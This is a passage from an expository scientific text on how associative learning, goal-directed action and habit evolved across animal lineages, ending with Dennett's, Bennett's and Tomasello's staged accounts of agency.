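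Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the protocol with a larger sample and did not get the same result. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that his version was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, compared the two set-ups and argued that their differences could not explain the different result. It is better to treat learning in peas as an open question until a laboratory with no stake in the dispute repeats the original set-up exactly.

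### Animals without a central brain

Sea anemones and jellyfish have neurons but no central brain. In 2023 Gaëlle Botton-Amiot, Pedro Martinez and Simon Sprecher paired a light with an electric shock for the starlet sea anemone, *Nematostella vectensis*. The anemones began to contract at the light alone, more than anemones that had received the light and shock at separate times. That comparison makes the study stronger evidence of associative learning than most of the work on single cells.

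The same year, Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues studied *Tripedalia cystophora*, a box jellyfish the size of a fingernail. It hunts among mangrove roots and has to see them in time to avoid them. The researchers put jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on its wall. The low contrast made the grey stripes look like distant roots, so at first the animals often bumped into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes, they kept about 50% further from the wall, hit it half as often and made about four times as many successful turns away.

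To find out where the learning happened, the team removed the small sense organs that carry the jellyfish's eyes and showed the isolated organs moving grey bars. At first, the organs did not respond to low-contrast bars. After the researchers paired the bars with weak electrical pulses that imitated the signal from a collision, the organs began to send the signals that make a jellyfish turn away. So a structure of about a thousand neurons can learn to associate what it sees with a collision signal.

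The jellyfish is more interesting than the anemone for the history of agency because it learns from steering badly to steer differently, which is a simple case of adjusting control to results. As far as published work shows, neither animal has been given the harder tests of UAL, such as learning about a pair of stimuli or a delayed shock. An anemone might fail these tests, but no one knows yet.

### Worms

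The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and learns associations in several kinds of task. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes one in which worms go through a T-shaped maze five times with food in one arm, then five times with no food. Normal worms favour the arm that had held the food. Mutants with a fault in the gene *cat-2*, which affects dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons, find the food normally in training but are much less likely to return to that arm afterwards.

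This learning is not always reliable. In *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025) exposed hungry worms to butanone, a smell they normally like. Earlier reports had found that worms like the smell less after this treatment because they link it with starvation. In this experiment, the worms' reactions varied between trials from strong avoidance to enhanced attraction, while worms exposed only to the solvent were consistently attracted to butanone. The researchers suspect that such learning may be rare in nature, where conditions vary far more than in a laboratory.

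Some results suggest that worms do more than link single stimuli. Barron and colleagues credit them with context learning, blocking and patterning, among other abilities. Catharine Rankin tested context learning by habituating *C. elegans* to taps on dishes containing a particular salt. An hour later, the worms responded less to the taps if the same salt was present. In 2013 Jose Prados and colleagues reported blocking in planarians, a kind of flatworm. In blocking, a cue that already predicts an outcome prevents learning about a new cue presented with it.

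Patterning tests whether an animal can learn about a compound stimulus. Bronfman and colleagues held that no one had shown such learning in *C. elegans*, while Barron and colleagues include patterning in their list for worms. This apparent disagreement may come from the type of test. In positive patterning, two smells together bring food and either smell alone brings nothing. A worm could pass by giving each smell a small value and responding only when the total is high enough. In negative patterning, either smell alone brings food and the two together bring nothing. Adding values cannot solve this, as it could not solve the rat's task with the tone and the light.

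### Insects

Honeybees have passed tests of negative patterning, the harder form of patterning. In 2015 Jean-Marc Devaud, Martin Giurfa and colleagues anaesthetised bees' mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain that are most important for memory. The bees could still tell smells apart and learn simple discriminations, but they failed both positive and negative patterning. This fits the idea that learning about compounds needs brain structures that simpler learning does not. Using the same technique with second-order and trace conditioning could test the prediction of Birch and colleagues that damage to one component also affects the others.

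Bees can also learn a relation between stimuli. In 2001 Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly past a coloured sample into a fork, where the arm with the matching colour led to sugar water. The bees then matched patterns of black and white stripes that they had not seen in training, and other bees learned to choose whichever stimulus did not match. Some transferred the rule from smells to colours. The task requires a bee to remember the sample while it flies to the fork, though it is not one of the five components of UAL.

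Most tests of trace conditioning in bees and flies use smells, and Birch and colleagues note that a smell may linger until the reward or shock arrives, which would leave no gap in time for the insect to bridge. The visual matching task avoids this problem because the sample disappears as soon as the bee has flown past it. The task shows that bees can keep a stimulus in mind for a few seconds, but not that they can link a vanished stimulus to a later reward, which is what trace conditioning requires.

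Fruit flies can learn negative patterning if they get more training, as Guillaume Isabel and colleagues showed in 2020. In 2011, Barbara Webb and colleagues had tested flies on mixtures of smells paired with shocks and found that they solved positive patterning but not negative patterning. That result could reasonably have suggested that flies cannot learn about compounds as units. With repetition, however, the flies in the 2020 study seemed to stop treating the mixture as the sum of its parts.

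Larvae of the same species provide the clearest negative result on any component of UAL. *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* (2024) describes an experiment in which larvae had three trials with one smell paired with sugar, then met that smell once more, either together with a new smell or separately from it. The larvae liked the new smell better if the two had come together, which looks like second-order conditioning. But the same difference appeared in control groups that had never had a chance to link the first smell with sugar, so the value of the sugar could not have caused it. A version with electric shocks gave no evidence of second-order conditioning either.

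A single trial with the new smell may have been too little training, given the history of negative patterning in adults. If the result holds, adult flies have an ability that larvae lack. Researchers could then watch the components appear as a fly develops and see whether they appear together.

### Molluscs

Molluscs range from animals with very simple nervous systems to octopuses, which have about half a billion neurons. Pond snails (*Lymnaea stagnalis*) show second-order conditioning with simple tastes. As far as Birch and colleagues know, no one has investigated whether these snails can match one compound stimulus to another. The snails could be evidence that the components of unlimited associative learning (UAL) don't always occur together, because they have one component in a lineage that supposedly lacks the full set.

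The evidence on octopuses is weaker than their reputation suggests. In one experiment that supporters of UAL cite, octopuses learned through electric shocks not to attack a red ball, but still approached a white ball of the same shape. *Designing Brains for Pain* criticises the use of this result, noting that the researchers who studied the circuit found that a simple feed-forward model could explain it. An octopus could also choose correctly by brightness alone, so the task shows that octopuses can learn about a feature of an object, but not that they can learn about a combination of features.

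There is better evidence that cephalopods can revise what they have learned. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues trained six cuttlefish to approach one of two visual markers for food, then swapped the markers. The cuttlefish that learned both stages faster also tended to wait longer for preferred prey when less attractive prey was available immediately. Six animals are enough to show that cuttlefish can learn the swap, but too few to say much about why individuals differ. No one has reported testing cephalopods for second-order or trace conditioning, although Ginsburg and Jablonka count them among the three groups with UAL.

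### Fish and other vertebrates

Goldfish have the most complete evidence of flexible learning outside mammals and birds. Birch and colleagues cite evidence from separate experiments of second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compounds in goldfish.

Some vertebrates are hard to test for learning. *Assessing circuit function in the developing Xenopus tadpole*, a survey from 2026, reports that earlier researchers struggled to obtain reliable associative learning from clawed frog tadpoles with the usual forms of conditioning. Researchers respond to such results in tadpoles by looking for a better task, but many readers would have taken the same results from a flatworm as evidence that it could not learn.

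A fish can also do better than a primate when the task suits it. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, and they benefit from serving a passing visitor before a resident, because the visitor may leave. In 2012 Lucie Salwiczek, Redouan Bshary and colleagues offered animals two plates with equal food, and removed one plate if the animal ate from the other first. Adult cleaner wrasse learned to start with the removable plate faster than capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orang-utans did. The task resembles the choice wrasse face when feeding, so the result doesn't show that they are generally more flexible than chimpanzees.

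### The components compared

The table rates the evidence for each of the five components in the main lineages. "Shown" means that experiments support the ability, and "unclear" means that results conflict or have a simpler explanation. "No known test" means that no test was found, though an old or specialist journal may contain one. For revaluation, an animal that learns a reversed rule counts as shown, but one that only stops responding when the reward or shock stops counts as unclear.

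| Lineage | Novel stimuli | Compounds | Second-order | Trace | Revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium*, *Stentor* | unclear | no known test | no known test | unclear | unclear |
| Pea plants | unclear | no known test | no known test | no known test | no known test |
| Anemones, box jellyfish | shown | no known test | no known test | no known test | no known test |
| Nematodes, flatworms | shown, but variable | unclear | no known test | no known test | unclear |
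| Honeybees | shown | shown | shown | unclear | shown |
| Fruit flies | shown | shown after long training | shown in adults, not found in larvae | unclear | shown |
| Sea slugs, snails | shown | no known matching test | shown in some snails | no known test | unclear |
| Octopuses, cuttlefish | shown | unclear | no known test | no known test | shown |
| Goldfish | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown |
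| Rats, pigeons | shown | shown | shown | shown | shown |

The table can't show whether these abilities are correlated, because that would require some species that have each ability and some that are confirmed to lack it. The abilities seem to cluster, since the rows for vertebrates and insects are nearly full and those for plants, single cells and jellyfish are nearly empty. But most of the gaps are abilities that haven't been tested for. Only fly larvae have been tested for an ability and found not to show it, and adult flies have that ability.

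There are also fewer independent cases than species. Rats, pigeons and goldfish may all have inherited their abilities from one early vertebrate, and bees and flies from one early insect. If UAL evolved three times, there are at most three cases in which the components could have come together independently. For one of these, the cephalopods, evidence is missing on two components and doubtful on a third. This is too little evidence to distinguish a cluster from a patchwork, though it fits a cluster slightly better because no fully tested lineage has yet shown a clear exception.

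### How task design and publication bias affect the pattern

Bad tests can make abilities that occur together seem to occur separately. Suppose a species has all five abilities, each test detects its ability 70% of the time, and the tests fail independently. All five abilities would show up only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so about five in six such species would appear to lack at least one. This problem has occurred in practice with flies, which showed negative patterning only after longer training, and with *Stentor*, when a 1967 experiment used the wrong species.

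Differences in method can also create a false cluster. Researchers have spent a century adapting tasks to rats and pigeons, and several decades adapting them to bees. They know what these animals like to eat, what they can sense and how long they need to learn. Few laboratories know that much about anemones or flatworms. A table of abilities therefore partly reflects how much effort scientists have put into each animal.

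Publication bias is another problem, because a journal is more likely to accept a report that peas or single cells can learn than a report that they did not. If 20 laboratories each tested a plant that cannot learn, and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one positive result would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and readers might see only that result. *Debunking a myth* cites Adelman's review of studies of associative learning in plants, most from the 1960s. The results were mixed, and no one had replicated any of the positive ones.

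But people can also be biased against surprising results. Gershman and colleagues think that reviewers and readers were less critical of experiments that failed to find learning in single cells, because they expected that result. Their criticism is fair, although Gershman now has a positive result of his own to defend. Both biases would be smaller if researchers registered their designs in advance and journals agreed to publish the results either way.

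Snails would be the best test of the cluster. Pond snails already pass one of the more demanding tests, second-order conditioning, and they belong to a group that Ginsburg and Jablonka think has only limited learning. Researchers could train the same snails on compounds, trace conditioning and reversed rewards, using tastes and smells they are known to distinguish. They would first need to adjust the amount of training until the snails reliably learned a simple association. If the snails then failed with compounds and delays but still showed second-order conditioning, the five components would not always occur together in that lineage. If they passed, UAL would be more widespread than Ginsburg and Jablonka believed, and its origin might be older.

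## Goal-directed action and how it is tested in animals

An animal that changes direction when its food moves may have learned a new response without knowing that turning brings food. Much of the evidence that animals can revise what they have learned can be explained this way, including the evidence from the cuttlefish that adapted when a pair of markers was swapped. To rule this out, an experimenter must see the animal change its behaviour before it could have learned a new response.

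On Dickinson and Balleine's account, an action is goal-directed when the animal knows what the action causes and wants that result now. The psychologist Michael Tomasello uses the term more broadly, applying it to the earliest vertebrates. According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, an animal can lack information about what its action causes or about the result's current value, or have both and fail to combine them when it acts.

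### Outcome devaluation

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, so those rats came to dislike them. When given the lever again, these rats pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets, even though no pellets came during the test.

The rats had not become ill after pressing, so the illness could not have weakened pressing directly. They also received no pellets during the test, so they could not learn then that pressing led to food they now disliked. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain that the change in the food's value should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces the food and can judge the food by its current needs.

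Illness might also make a rat less active or make it dislike the whole box. Researchers therefore use two actions and two rewards. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a version in which rats learn, in separate sessions, to press one lever for food pellets and another for a sugar solution. They then eat or drink as much as they like of one reward. In the test, both levers are available together for the first time and neither produces a reward. The rats press more on the lever that had produced the reward they have not just had. A general loss of appetite or energy would have reduced pressing on both levers.

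What a rat wants also depends partly on learning. In a 1995 study, *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press for pellets while hungry. When they were later tested well fed, they pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets in that state. A rat apparently has to learn that pellets are less attractive on a full stomach before this affects its pressing. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

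### Contingency degradation

The second test changes what the action causes without changing how attractive the reward is. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance in any other second. The contingency, meaning the difference that pressing makes, is 5 percentage points. The experimenters then add free pellets, with a 5% chance in every second without a press. Food follows a press as often as before, but the contingency is now zero. If food only strengthened whatever response came before it, the rat would probably keep pressing. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, report that animals press less, which suggests that they keep track of what their actions cause.

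Free food could also reduce pressing by filling the animal up or keeping it busy. To control for this, the marmosets in *Controlling one's world* were trained on two actions that earned different juices. In some sessions the free juice was the same kind the action earned, and in others it was the juice earned by the other action. The marmosets cut back more when it was the same kind, so distraction by the free juice cannot explain the whole effect.

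Researchers can run both tests on the same animals. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats learned to press a lever and push a tilting bar, then went through devaluation, retraining and degradation. The experimenters silenced either the cells that carry signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the cortex, or the cells that carry signals back. The two pathways contributed differently, as one would expect if goal-directed action has separable parts.

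### How an action becomes a habit

Rats do not stay goal-directed under all conditions. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe an early experiment in which Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation, while rats trained far beyond mastery kept working for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call such persistent pressing a habit, a response that the situation triggers whether or not the animal wants the result. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots the results of one such study, in which rats that had earned 120 rewards in training were sensitive to devaluation at the start of the test, but rats that had earned 360 were not.

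Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training produces habits because the animal stops experiencing the link between effort and reward, and that the amount of training does not matter in itself. Once an animal presses a lever at a high, steady rate, it no longer sees what happens when it presses more or less.

Reward schedules illustrate this. On a ratio schedule that rewards an average of one press in 20, a rat gets one reward a minute if it presses 20 times and two if it presses 40 times. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after an average of 30 seconds and is delivered at the next press. A rat that presses at random moments about 20 times a minute gets about 1.8 rewards a minute, and doubling its pressing rate raises this only to about 1.9, though it must still press to get any reward. Rats trained on interval schedules form habits sooner than rats trained on ratio schedules,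 as Dickinson's explanation predicts. In 2011 Klossek and colleagues reported similar evidence from young children, who stayed goal-directed if they practised choosing between two actions but not if they practised one action at a time.

Long training has not produced habits in every laboratory. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) titled their paper *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Strain also affects whether habits form. In *Male DAT Val559 Mice Exhibit Compulsive Behavior under Devalued Reward Conditions*, normal mice of a mixed strain remained sensitive to devaluation on an interval schedule that had produced habits in another strain, though they were more sensitive on a ratio schedule.

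A recent mouse experiment gives clearer evidence that the amount of training matters. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice for either two or seven days to press a lever for a flavoured drink on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. Before the devaluation test, each mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes, either the flavour it had worked for or another one. Mice trained for two days pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while mice trained for seven days pressed equally after either flavour.

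The team also ran an omission test, in which the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed. Each press restarted the clock, so the best policy was not to press. Mice with little training soon pressed less, while the overtrained mice kept pressing and lost rewards.

In another group of overtrained mice, the researchers used a drug to silence cells in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for habits. These mice passed both tests, as if they had had little training. Long practice had not erased what they knew about the lever and the drink, since they used that knowledge again once the habit was blocked.

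### Cached values and values computed from a model

Computer scientists distinguish two ways a learner can choose actions. It can store a single number for each action, called its cached value, and raise or lower that number according to how well the action turns out. Or it can keep a model of what leads to what, and use it to work out an action's value when it needs to choose. Since a 2005 paper by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, many neuroscientists have used this distinction to explain habits and goal-directed action.

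Suppose a rat's left lever brings food worth 1 and its right lever brings food worth 0.6. The food arrives a moment after the press, so the rat discounts both by 10%. After long training, the cached values are 0.9 for the left lever and 0.54 for the right. The rat then becomes ill after eating the left lever's food in its home cage. The left lever's cached value stays at 0.9, because cached values change only when the rat presses a lever and experiences the result. But the food is now worth −0.5 to the rat, so a model that links the left lever to that food values the lever at −0.45. Both methods still give 0.54 for the right lever.

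Now suppose the rat mixes the two methods, giving the model a weight w between 0 and 1. The left lever is then worth (1 − w) × 0.9 + w × (−0.45), or 0.9 − 1.35w. The right lever is worth 0.54 whatever the weight.

| Weight on the model (w) | Left lever | Right lever | Better lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.54 | left |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.54 | left |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.54 | left |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | right |
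| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.54 | right |
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.54 | right |

The preference flips when w, the rat's reliance on the model, reaches about 0.27, where 0.9 − 1.35w = 0.54. A rat that always takes the lever it values more will therefore switch abruptly, even if w increases smoothly.

Real animals are less consistent. A common formula for the chance of choosing the left lever is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(0.36 − 1.35w))), where a higher β means more consistent choices. With β at 20, the chance of choosing left falls from 86% to 14% as w rises from 0.2 to 0.33. With β at 5, the same fall requires w to rise from 0 to 0.53. So a graded change in control produces a sharp change in choice only if the animal consistently picks the better option.

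The example also shows why researchers look closely at the start of the test. If each unrewarded press lowers the cached value by 10%, five presses on the left lever take it from 0.9 to 0.53, just below the right lever's value. Even a rat with no model would then switch.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray published a similar simulation in 2011, in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, in which a food worth +1 becomes worth −1 after poisoning. They argue that habits form because working out a value takes time, and once an animal has learned reliable cached values, the extra accuracy is no longer worth the delay.

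Experiments with people suggest that the two kinds of control mix. In one task, a first choice usually leads to one of two further sets of options and occasionally to the other. If a rare route leads to a reward, a learner with cached values will tend to repeat its first choice, while a learner with a model will tend to switch, since the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the rewarded set. The volunteers in *Devaluation and sequential decisions* showed both tendencies. Reward made them more likely to repeat a choice, but the size of this effect depended on whether the route had been usual or rare. They also shifted their choices in a devaluation test. The study had only 17 volunteers, but Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, also link reliance on a model to resistance to habits.

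### Looking ahead at a choice point

Rats sometimes appear to consult a model before they act. In the 1930s psychologists noticed that a rat at a fork in a maze often stops and looks one way, then the other. Edward Tolman called this vicarious trial and error, as if the rat were testing the routes without taking them.

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from rats' brains during such pauses. The hippocampus contains cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place, so the pattern of firing indicates which place the brain is representing. While a rat paused at a fork, the represented place moved ahead of the rat, down one arm and then the other. This is good evidence that a rat can represent places it might go to next. The recordings do not show that the rat compared the rewards at the two ends, or that these representations determined its choice.

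Smith and Graybiel list fewer deliberations at decision points and faster, more uniform runs among the signs of a growing habit. Another maze experiment shows the same change. Rats start from the south arm of a plus-shaped maze and learn to turn right, into the east arm, for food. The experimenters then start them from the north arm. A rat that has learned where the food is turns left into the east arm, while a rat that has learned a movement turns right into the west arm. In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh found that most rats went to the east arm after one week of training, but most turned right after two. When the researchers numbed part of the striatum in the rats with longer training, most of them went to the east arm again. As in the mice, long training had masked the earlier knowledge, which was still there.

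### When weak devaluation looks like habit

Researchers have had much more trouble producing habits in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days did not. In five experiments, two of which repeated Tricomi's, de Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits through longer training. In another of the five, volunteers learned to press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist, then the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. People who had practised 33 times with each warning signal were no more likely to keep pressing for the disconnected wrist than people who had practised twice.

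Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found that longer training made no difference. But in their studies, most people in every group did not respond less after devaluation. Both teams concluded that the task produced habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned during the test, so they might have been saving it for later, or they might have stopped eating before they were full. In either case, they were pressing to get the snack, and the experimenters had mistaken goal-directed action for habit.

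The test used money in place of food. Pressing one key sometimes earned a picture of a gold bar, and pressing another earned a diamond, each worth the same amount. Some students practised for one day and others for three. The students then read on screen that one of the two rewards would now cost them money. Both practice groups sharply cut their pressing for that reward. A statistical sorting of the 107 students analysed placed 71 in a group that adjusted strongly and 36 in one that adjusted less, though most of those 36 still adjusted to some extent. Students who had practised for three days were more likely to adjust strongly (40 of 52, against 31 of 55 after one day), the opposite of what habit learning predicts.

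Students who rated the devalued reward as less unpleasant also changed their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32. Reanalysing the two earlier data sets gave weaker correlations in the same direction, 0.20 and 0.28. All three correlations are modest, and inattentive participants might both rate and press carelessly, which would produce a correlation even if weak devaluation were not the cause. The team had also predicted one group rather than two, and had not planned the reanalysis in advance. Even so, persistent pressing is not evidence of habit until the experimenter has checked that each individual has stopped wanting the reward.

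Some of the rats that seemed to have formed habits may have been misjudged in the same way. In the 1995 study, eating pellets when well fed no longer reduced pressing in rats with long training. A second experiment showed that this was because they had eaten more pellets while hungry, not because they had pressed more. In a third, overtrained rats pressed less once they had more experience of eating the pellets while well fed. They had needed more experience to learn that the food was now less appealing. The 2026 mouse study is less open to this doubt because its omission test gave the same result without relying on making the reward unattractive.

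People may still form habits that ordinary tests miss. In experiments cited by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, people made the old response when they had to respond very quickly, but acted according to their goals when they had more time.

### Which lineages have passed

Rats and mice have passed both tests many times, with the important controls in place. Among primates, marmosets have passed contingency degradation, and people pass devaluation easily. In 1997, Ludise Málková and colleagues showed that macaques that have eaten their fill of one food avoid objects that hide it. This is close to the standard devaluation test, but the monkeys may simply value the objects less, without knowing what a particular action brings.

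For birds, the best-known evidence comes from scrub jays, which hide food and return for it. In 1999 Nicola Clayton and Dickinson let jays store peanuts and dog kibble in different places, then fed them one of the two before they searched. The birds looked mainly where they had stored the other food, even when the experimenters had removed the stored food. The jays remembered what each place held and searched according to what they wanted at the time. The test differs from lever pressing because a jay can succeed by remembering places, without having learned from experience what an action causes.

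No published test in fish seems to meet the full standard. In one experiment, zebrafish that had learned to swim down a channel for an attractive reward swam just as fast when the reward became less attractive, and the researchers suggested that overtraining might have made the behaviour habitual. A test cannot show whether a fish acts on knowledge of the result if the fish meets the poorer reward during the task. It is also difficult to devalue food by feeding a fish that can go for days without eating. The evidence for revaluation is therefore weaker in goldfish than in rats, because a suitable test is missing rather than because goldfish failed one.

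Insects have come closer. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets* (Mizunami, 2021) describes experiments in which thirsty crickets learned that an odour came before a drop of water. After four pairings on one day, they preferred the odour the next day if they were still thirsty, but not if they had drunk their fill. After four pairings a day for three days, they preferred it even when they had drunk their fill. Twelve pairings in one day did not fully produce this effect, so the number of pairings alone does not explain it.

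These crickets had learned that one event predicts another, not that their own behaviour causes something. They may meet the condition about wanting the result, but nobody tested whether they knew what their actions cause. A simpler possible explanation is that drinking suppresses every response connected with water. According to *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets*, drinking did not change untrained crickets' preferences among odours or their ability to respond, but it could still suppress learned responses to water. The honeybee evidence avoids this problem because the experimenters paired the sugar with bitter quinine and left the bees hungry. The bees then responded less to the odour that had predicted sugar. Fruit flies also respond less once they have had enough sugar or water.

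Researchers have not yet tested whether insects know what their actions cause, partly because the necessary tasks are new. Wiggin, Hsiao and colleagues (2021), in *Rest Is Required to Learn an Appetitively-Reinforced Operant Task in Drosophila*, described the first task in which flies learn an action to get sugar. The flies learn to turn in a particular direction on a Y-shaped track. *Shaping of olfactory responses by taste in a new assay* (2025) described another method. Researchers could now add devaluation to such tasks by making the sugar bitter away from the track and then recording which way the flies turn when no sugar is available.

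No lineage has clearly failed a fair version of the test. Most known failures come from overtrained animals whose species pass with less training. Even passing the test shows little about how animals act outside the laboratory. *The drive to strive* warns that these procedures are very remote from foraging.

### A step between lineages or a shifting balance

In rodents and people, behavior seems to reflect a balance between goal-directed action and habit that shifts with practice, reward schedule and time pressure. An overtrained mouse acts out of habit, but it keeps the ability to act on its goals and can do so again when researchers silence one region of its brain. Evolution could change this balance gradually, by making some brains rely more on their internal models or form habits more slowly.

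An earlier step is still possible. A lineage with no model of what its actions cause would have a w of exactly zero, and gaining even a crude model would be a difference in kind. But the lever example shows how easily researchers could put that step in the wrong place if they relied on a choice test. An animal with a w of 0.2 would choose the same lever as one with no model, while a descendant with a w of 0.3 would choose the other. Someone who looked only at their choices could conclude that goal-directed action first appeared in the descendant, when it had only become slightly stronger.

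Tests that measure how much an animal changes its behaviour are therefore better for tracing evolution than pass-or-fail tests, and they are also better when adapted for AI systems. To find a real evolutionary step, researchers would need to compare lineages given matched amounts of training on an action, and find some that never adjust even when the reward has clearly lost its value. Insects and fish, the best candidates, have not yet been tested this way, so the evidence supports a shifting balance between goal-directed action and habit in mammals but leaves the origin of goal-directed action open.

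## Accounts of agency in stages, by Dennett, Bennett and Tomasello

The lever experiments leave open where goal-directed action began. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the entrepreneur Max Bennett and the psychologist Michael Tomasello have nevertheless each described the whole history of agency, or of the intelligence behind it, as a series of stages.

### Dennett's tower

Dennett described a "Tower of Generate and Test" in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He held that living things improve only by producing variants and keeping the ones that work. The floors of the tower differ in where the testing happens.

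Thin ice on a pond illustrates the four floors. Darwinian creatures have inborn behaviour. Some walk onto the ice and drown, and after many generations most of the survivors avoid it. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, falls through, climbs out and keeps off the ice afterwards. A Popperian creature imagines the ice breaking and walks round the pond. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our theories "die in our stead". A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, reads a warning sign. It uses words and other tools that earlier people made, so it benefits from tests that others have run.

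Which animals count as "Popperian" depends on how strictly we read the word. Dennett sometimes applied it to any animal that uses information from its surroundings to avoid acting blindly, which would include fish. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that classical conditioning would then be enough. Pavlov's dogs used a sound to guide their behaviour but did not compare the results of different actions. On the stricter reading, an animal has to work out what would happen if it did something. Godfrey-Smith thinks people clearly qualify and some mammals and birds might.

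### Bennett's five breakthroughs

In *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), Bennett ties each stage to a change in the brain and to a particular group of ancestors:

1. steering, in the first bilaterians, which sorted what they sensed into good and bad and turned towards the one and away from the other
2. reinforcing, in the first vertebrates, which learned by trial and error which actions brought reward
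3. simulating, in the first mammals, whose new outer layer of brain, the neocortex, let them imagine actions and events
4. mentalizing, in the first primates, which formed models of their own minds and of other animals' minds
5. speaking, in the first humans

Bennett's stages of reinforcing and simulating match Dennett's Skinnerian and Popperian floors. They also match the difference between cached values and values computed from a model, which makes Bennett's scheme testable. If simulating began with mammals, a lizard or a fish should keep working for food it no longer wants, however little training it has had. Without a proper devaluation test on fish, his boundary between early vertebrates and mammals rests more on brain anatomy than on behaviour.

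### Tomasello's control systems

In an interview on the podcast Mindscape, Tomasello uses squirrels to explain why agency evolved. Squirrels are born with the tendency to bury nuts, but natural selection could not have settled where a particular squirrel should bury a particular nut. A reflex such as blinking is enough when events are predictable, but when they are not, selection favours animals that can gather information and decide for themselves.

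Tomasello models such an animal as a feedback control system. It has a goal, perceives whether the world matches that goal, and acts when the two differ. A fan runs until someone turns it off, while a thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set value and responds to the difference. When Tomasello asked his 11-year-old daughter how to make a traffic light more intelligent, she suggested a camera to find the longest queue of cars.

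Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) describes four kinds of agent, which differ in how many layers of control supervise their behaviour. Tomasello (2024) calls these layers tiers in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*.

| Kind of agent | First appeared in | Living example | What it adds | Pressure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | early vertebrates | lizards | a decision to act or not | unpredictable surroundings |
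| Intentional | early mammals | squirrels | an executive tier that plans and chooses between options | competition with other goal-driven animals |
| Rational | early great apes | chimpanzees | a reflective tier that checks the executive tier's decisions | competition for fruit |
| Socially normative | early humans | people, including young children | goals and rules that people share and enforce together | dependence on partners for food, later on a cultural group |

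Tomasello's scheme has trouble with the simplest organisms. The anthropologist Kozintsev (2024) explains in his review of the book, *Вверх по ступеням агентности* ("Up the Staircase of Agency"), that Tomasello does not count nematodes as agents because they set no goals and make no decisions. But *E. coli* steers by feedback, as a thermostat does, and if a thermostat is a good model of agency, it is hard to see why a bacterium or a worm doesn't qualify. In the interview, Tomasello admits that he is speculating when he excludes organisms without a nervous system.

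Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, define agency much more broadly, as the activity by which an organism keeps itself alive and deals with its environment, so even a cell's metabolism counts. Yet they also divide agency into five levels, with the pursuit of preconceived goals at the top.

### One option or two

Tomasello claims that a lizard considers one action at a time, and that when its situation changes, it freezes and then responds to the new situation. A mammal, he claims, can hold two options in mind and choose between them. *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, emptywheel's blog post on his book, illustrates the contrast with squirrels that stop and look around several times while searching for a place to bury a nut.

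Lizards are more flexible than this may suggest. In 2012 Manuel Leal and Brian Powell covered a food well with a disc that their anole lizards had never seen. Some lizards bit the disc and lifted it, and others pushed it off with their snouts. When the experimenters changed which disc hid the food, some lizards learned the new rule. Tomasello could accept these results, since a lizard might decide repeatedly whether to act without ever comparing two actions.

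It is hard to tell such a series from a real choice. Tomasello discusses this problem most fully for human infants, who he thinks make only go or no-go decisions until about nine months old. In a 2007 experiment, six-month-olds saw two stuffed animals, one of which behaved more kindly than the other, and tended to reach for the kinder one. This looks like a choice, but the infants may have become attracted to the kinder animal earlier and simply gone for it.

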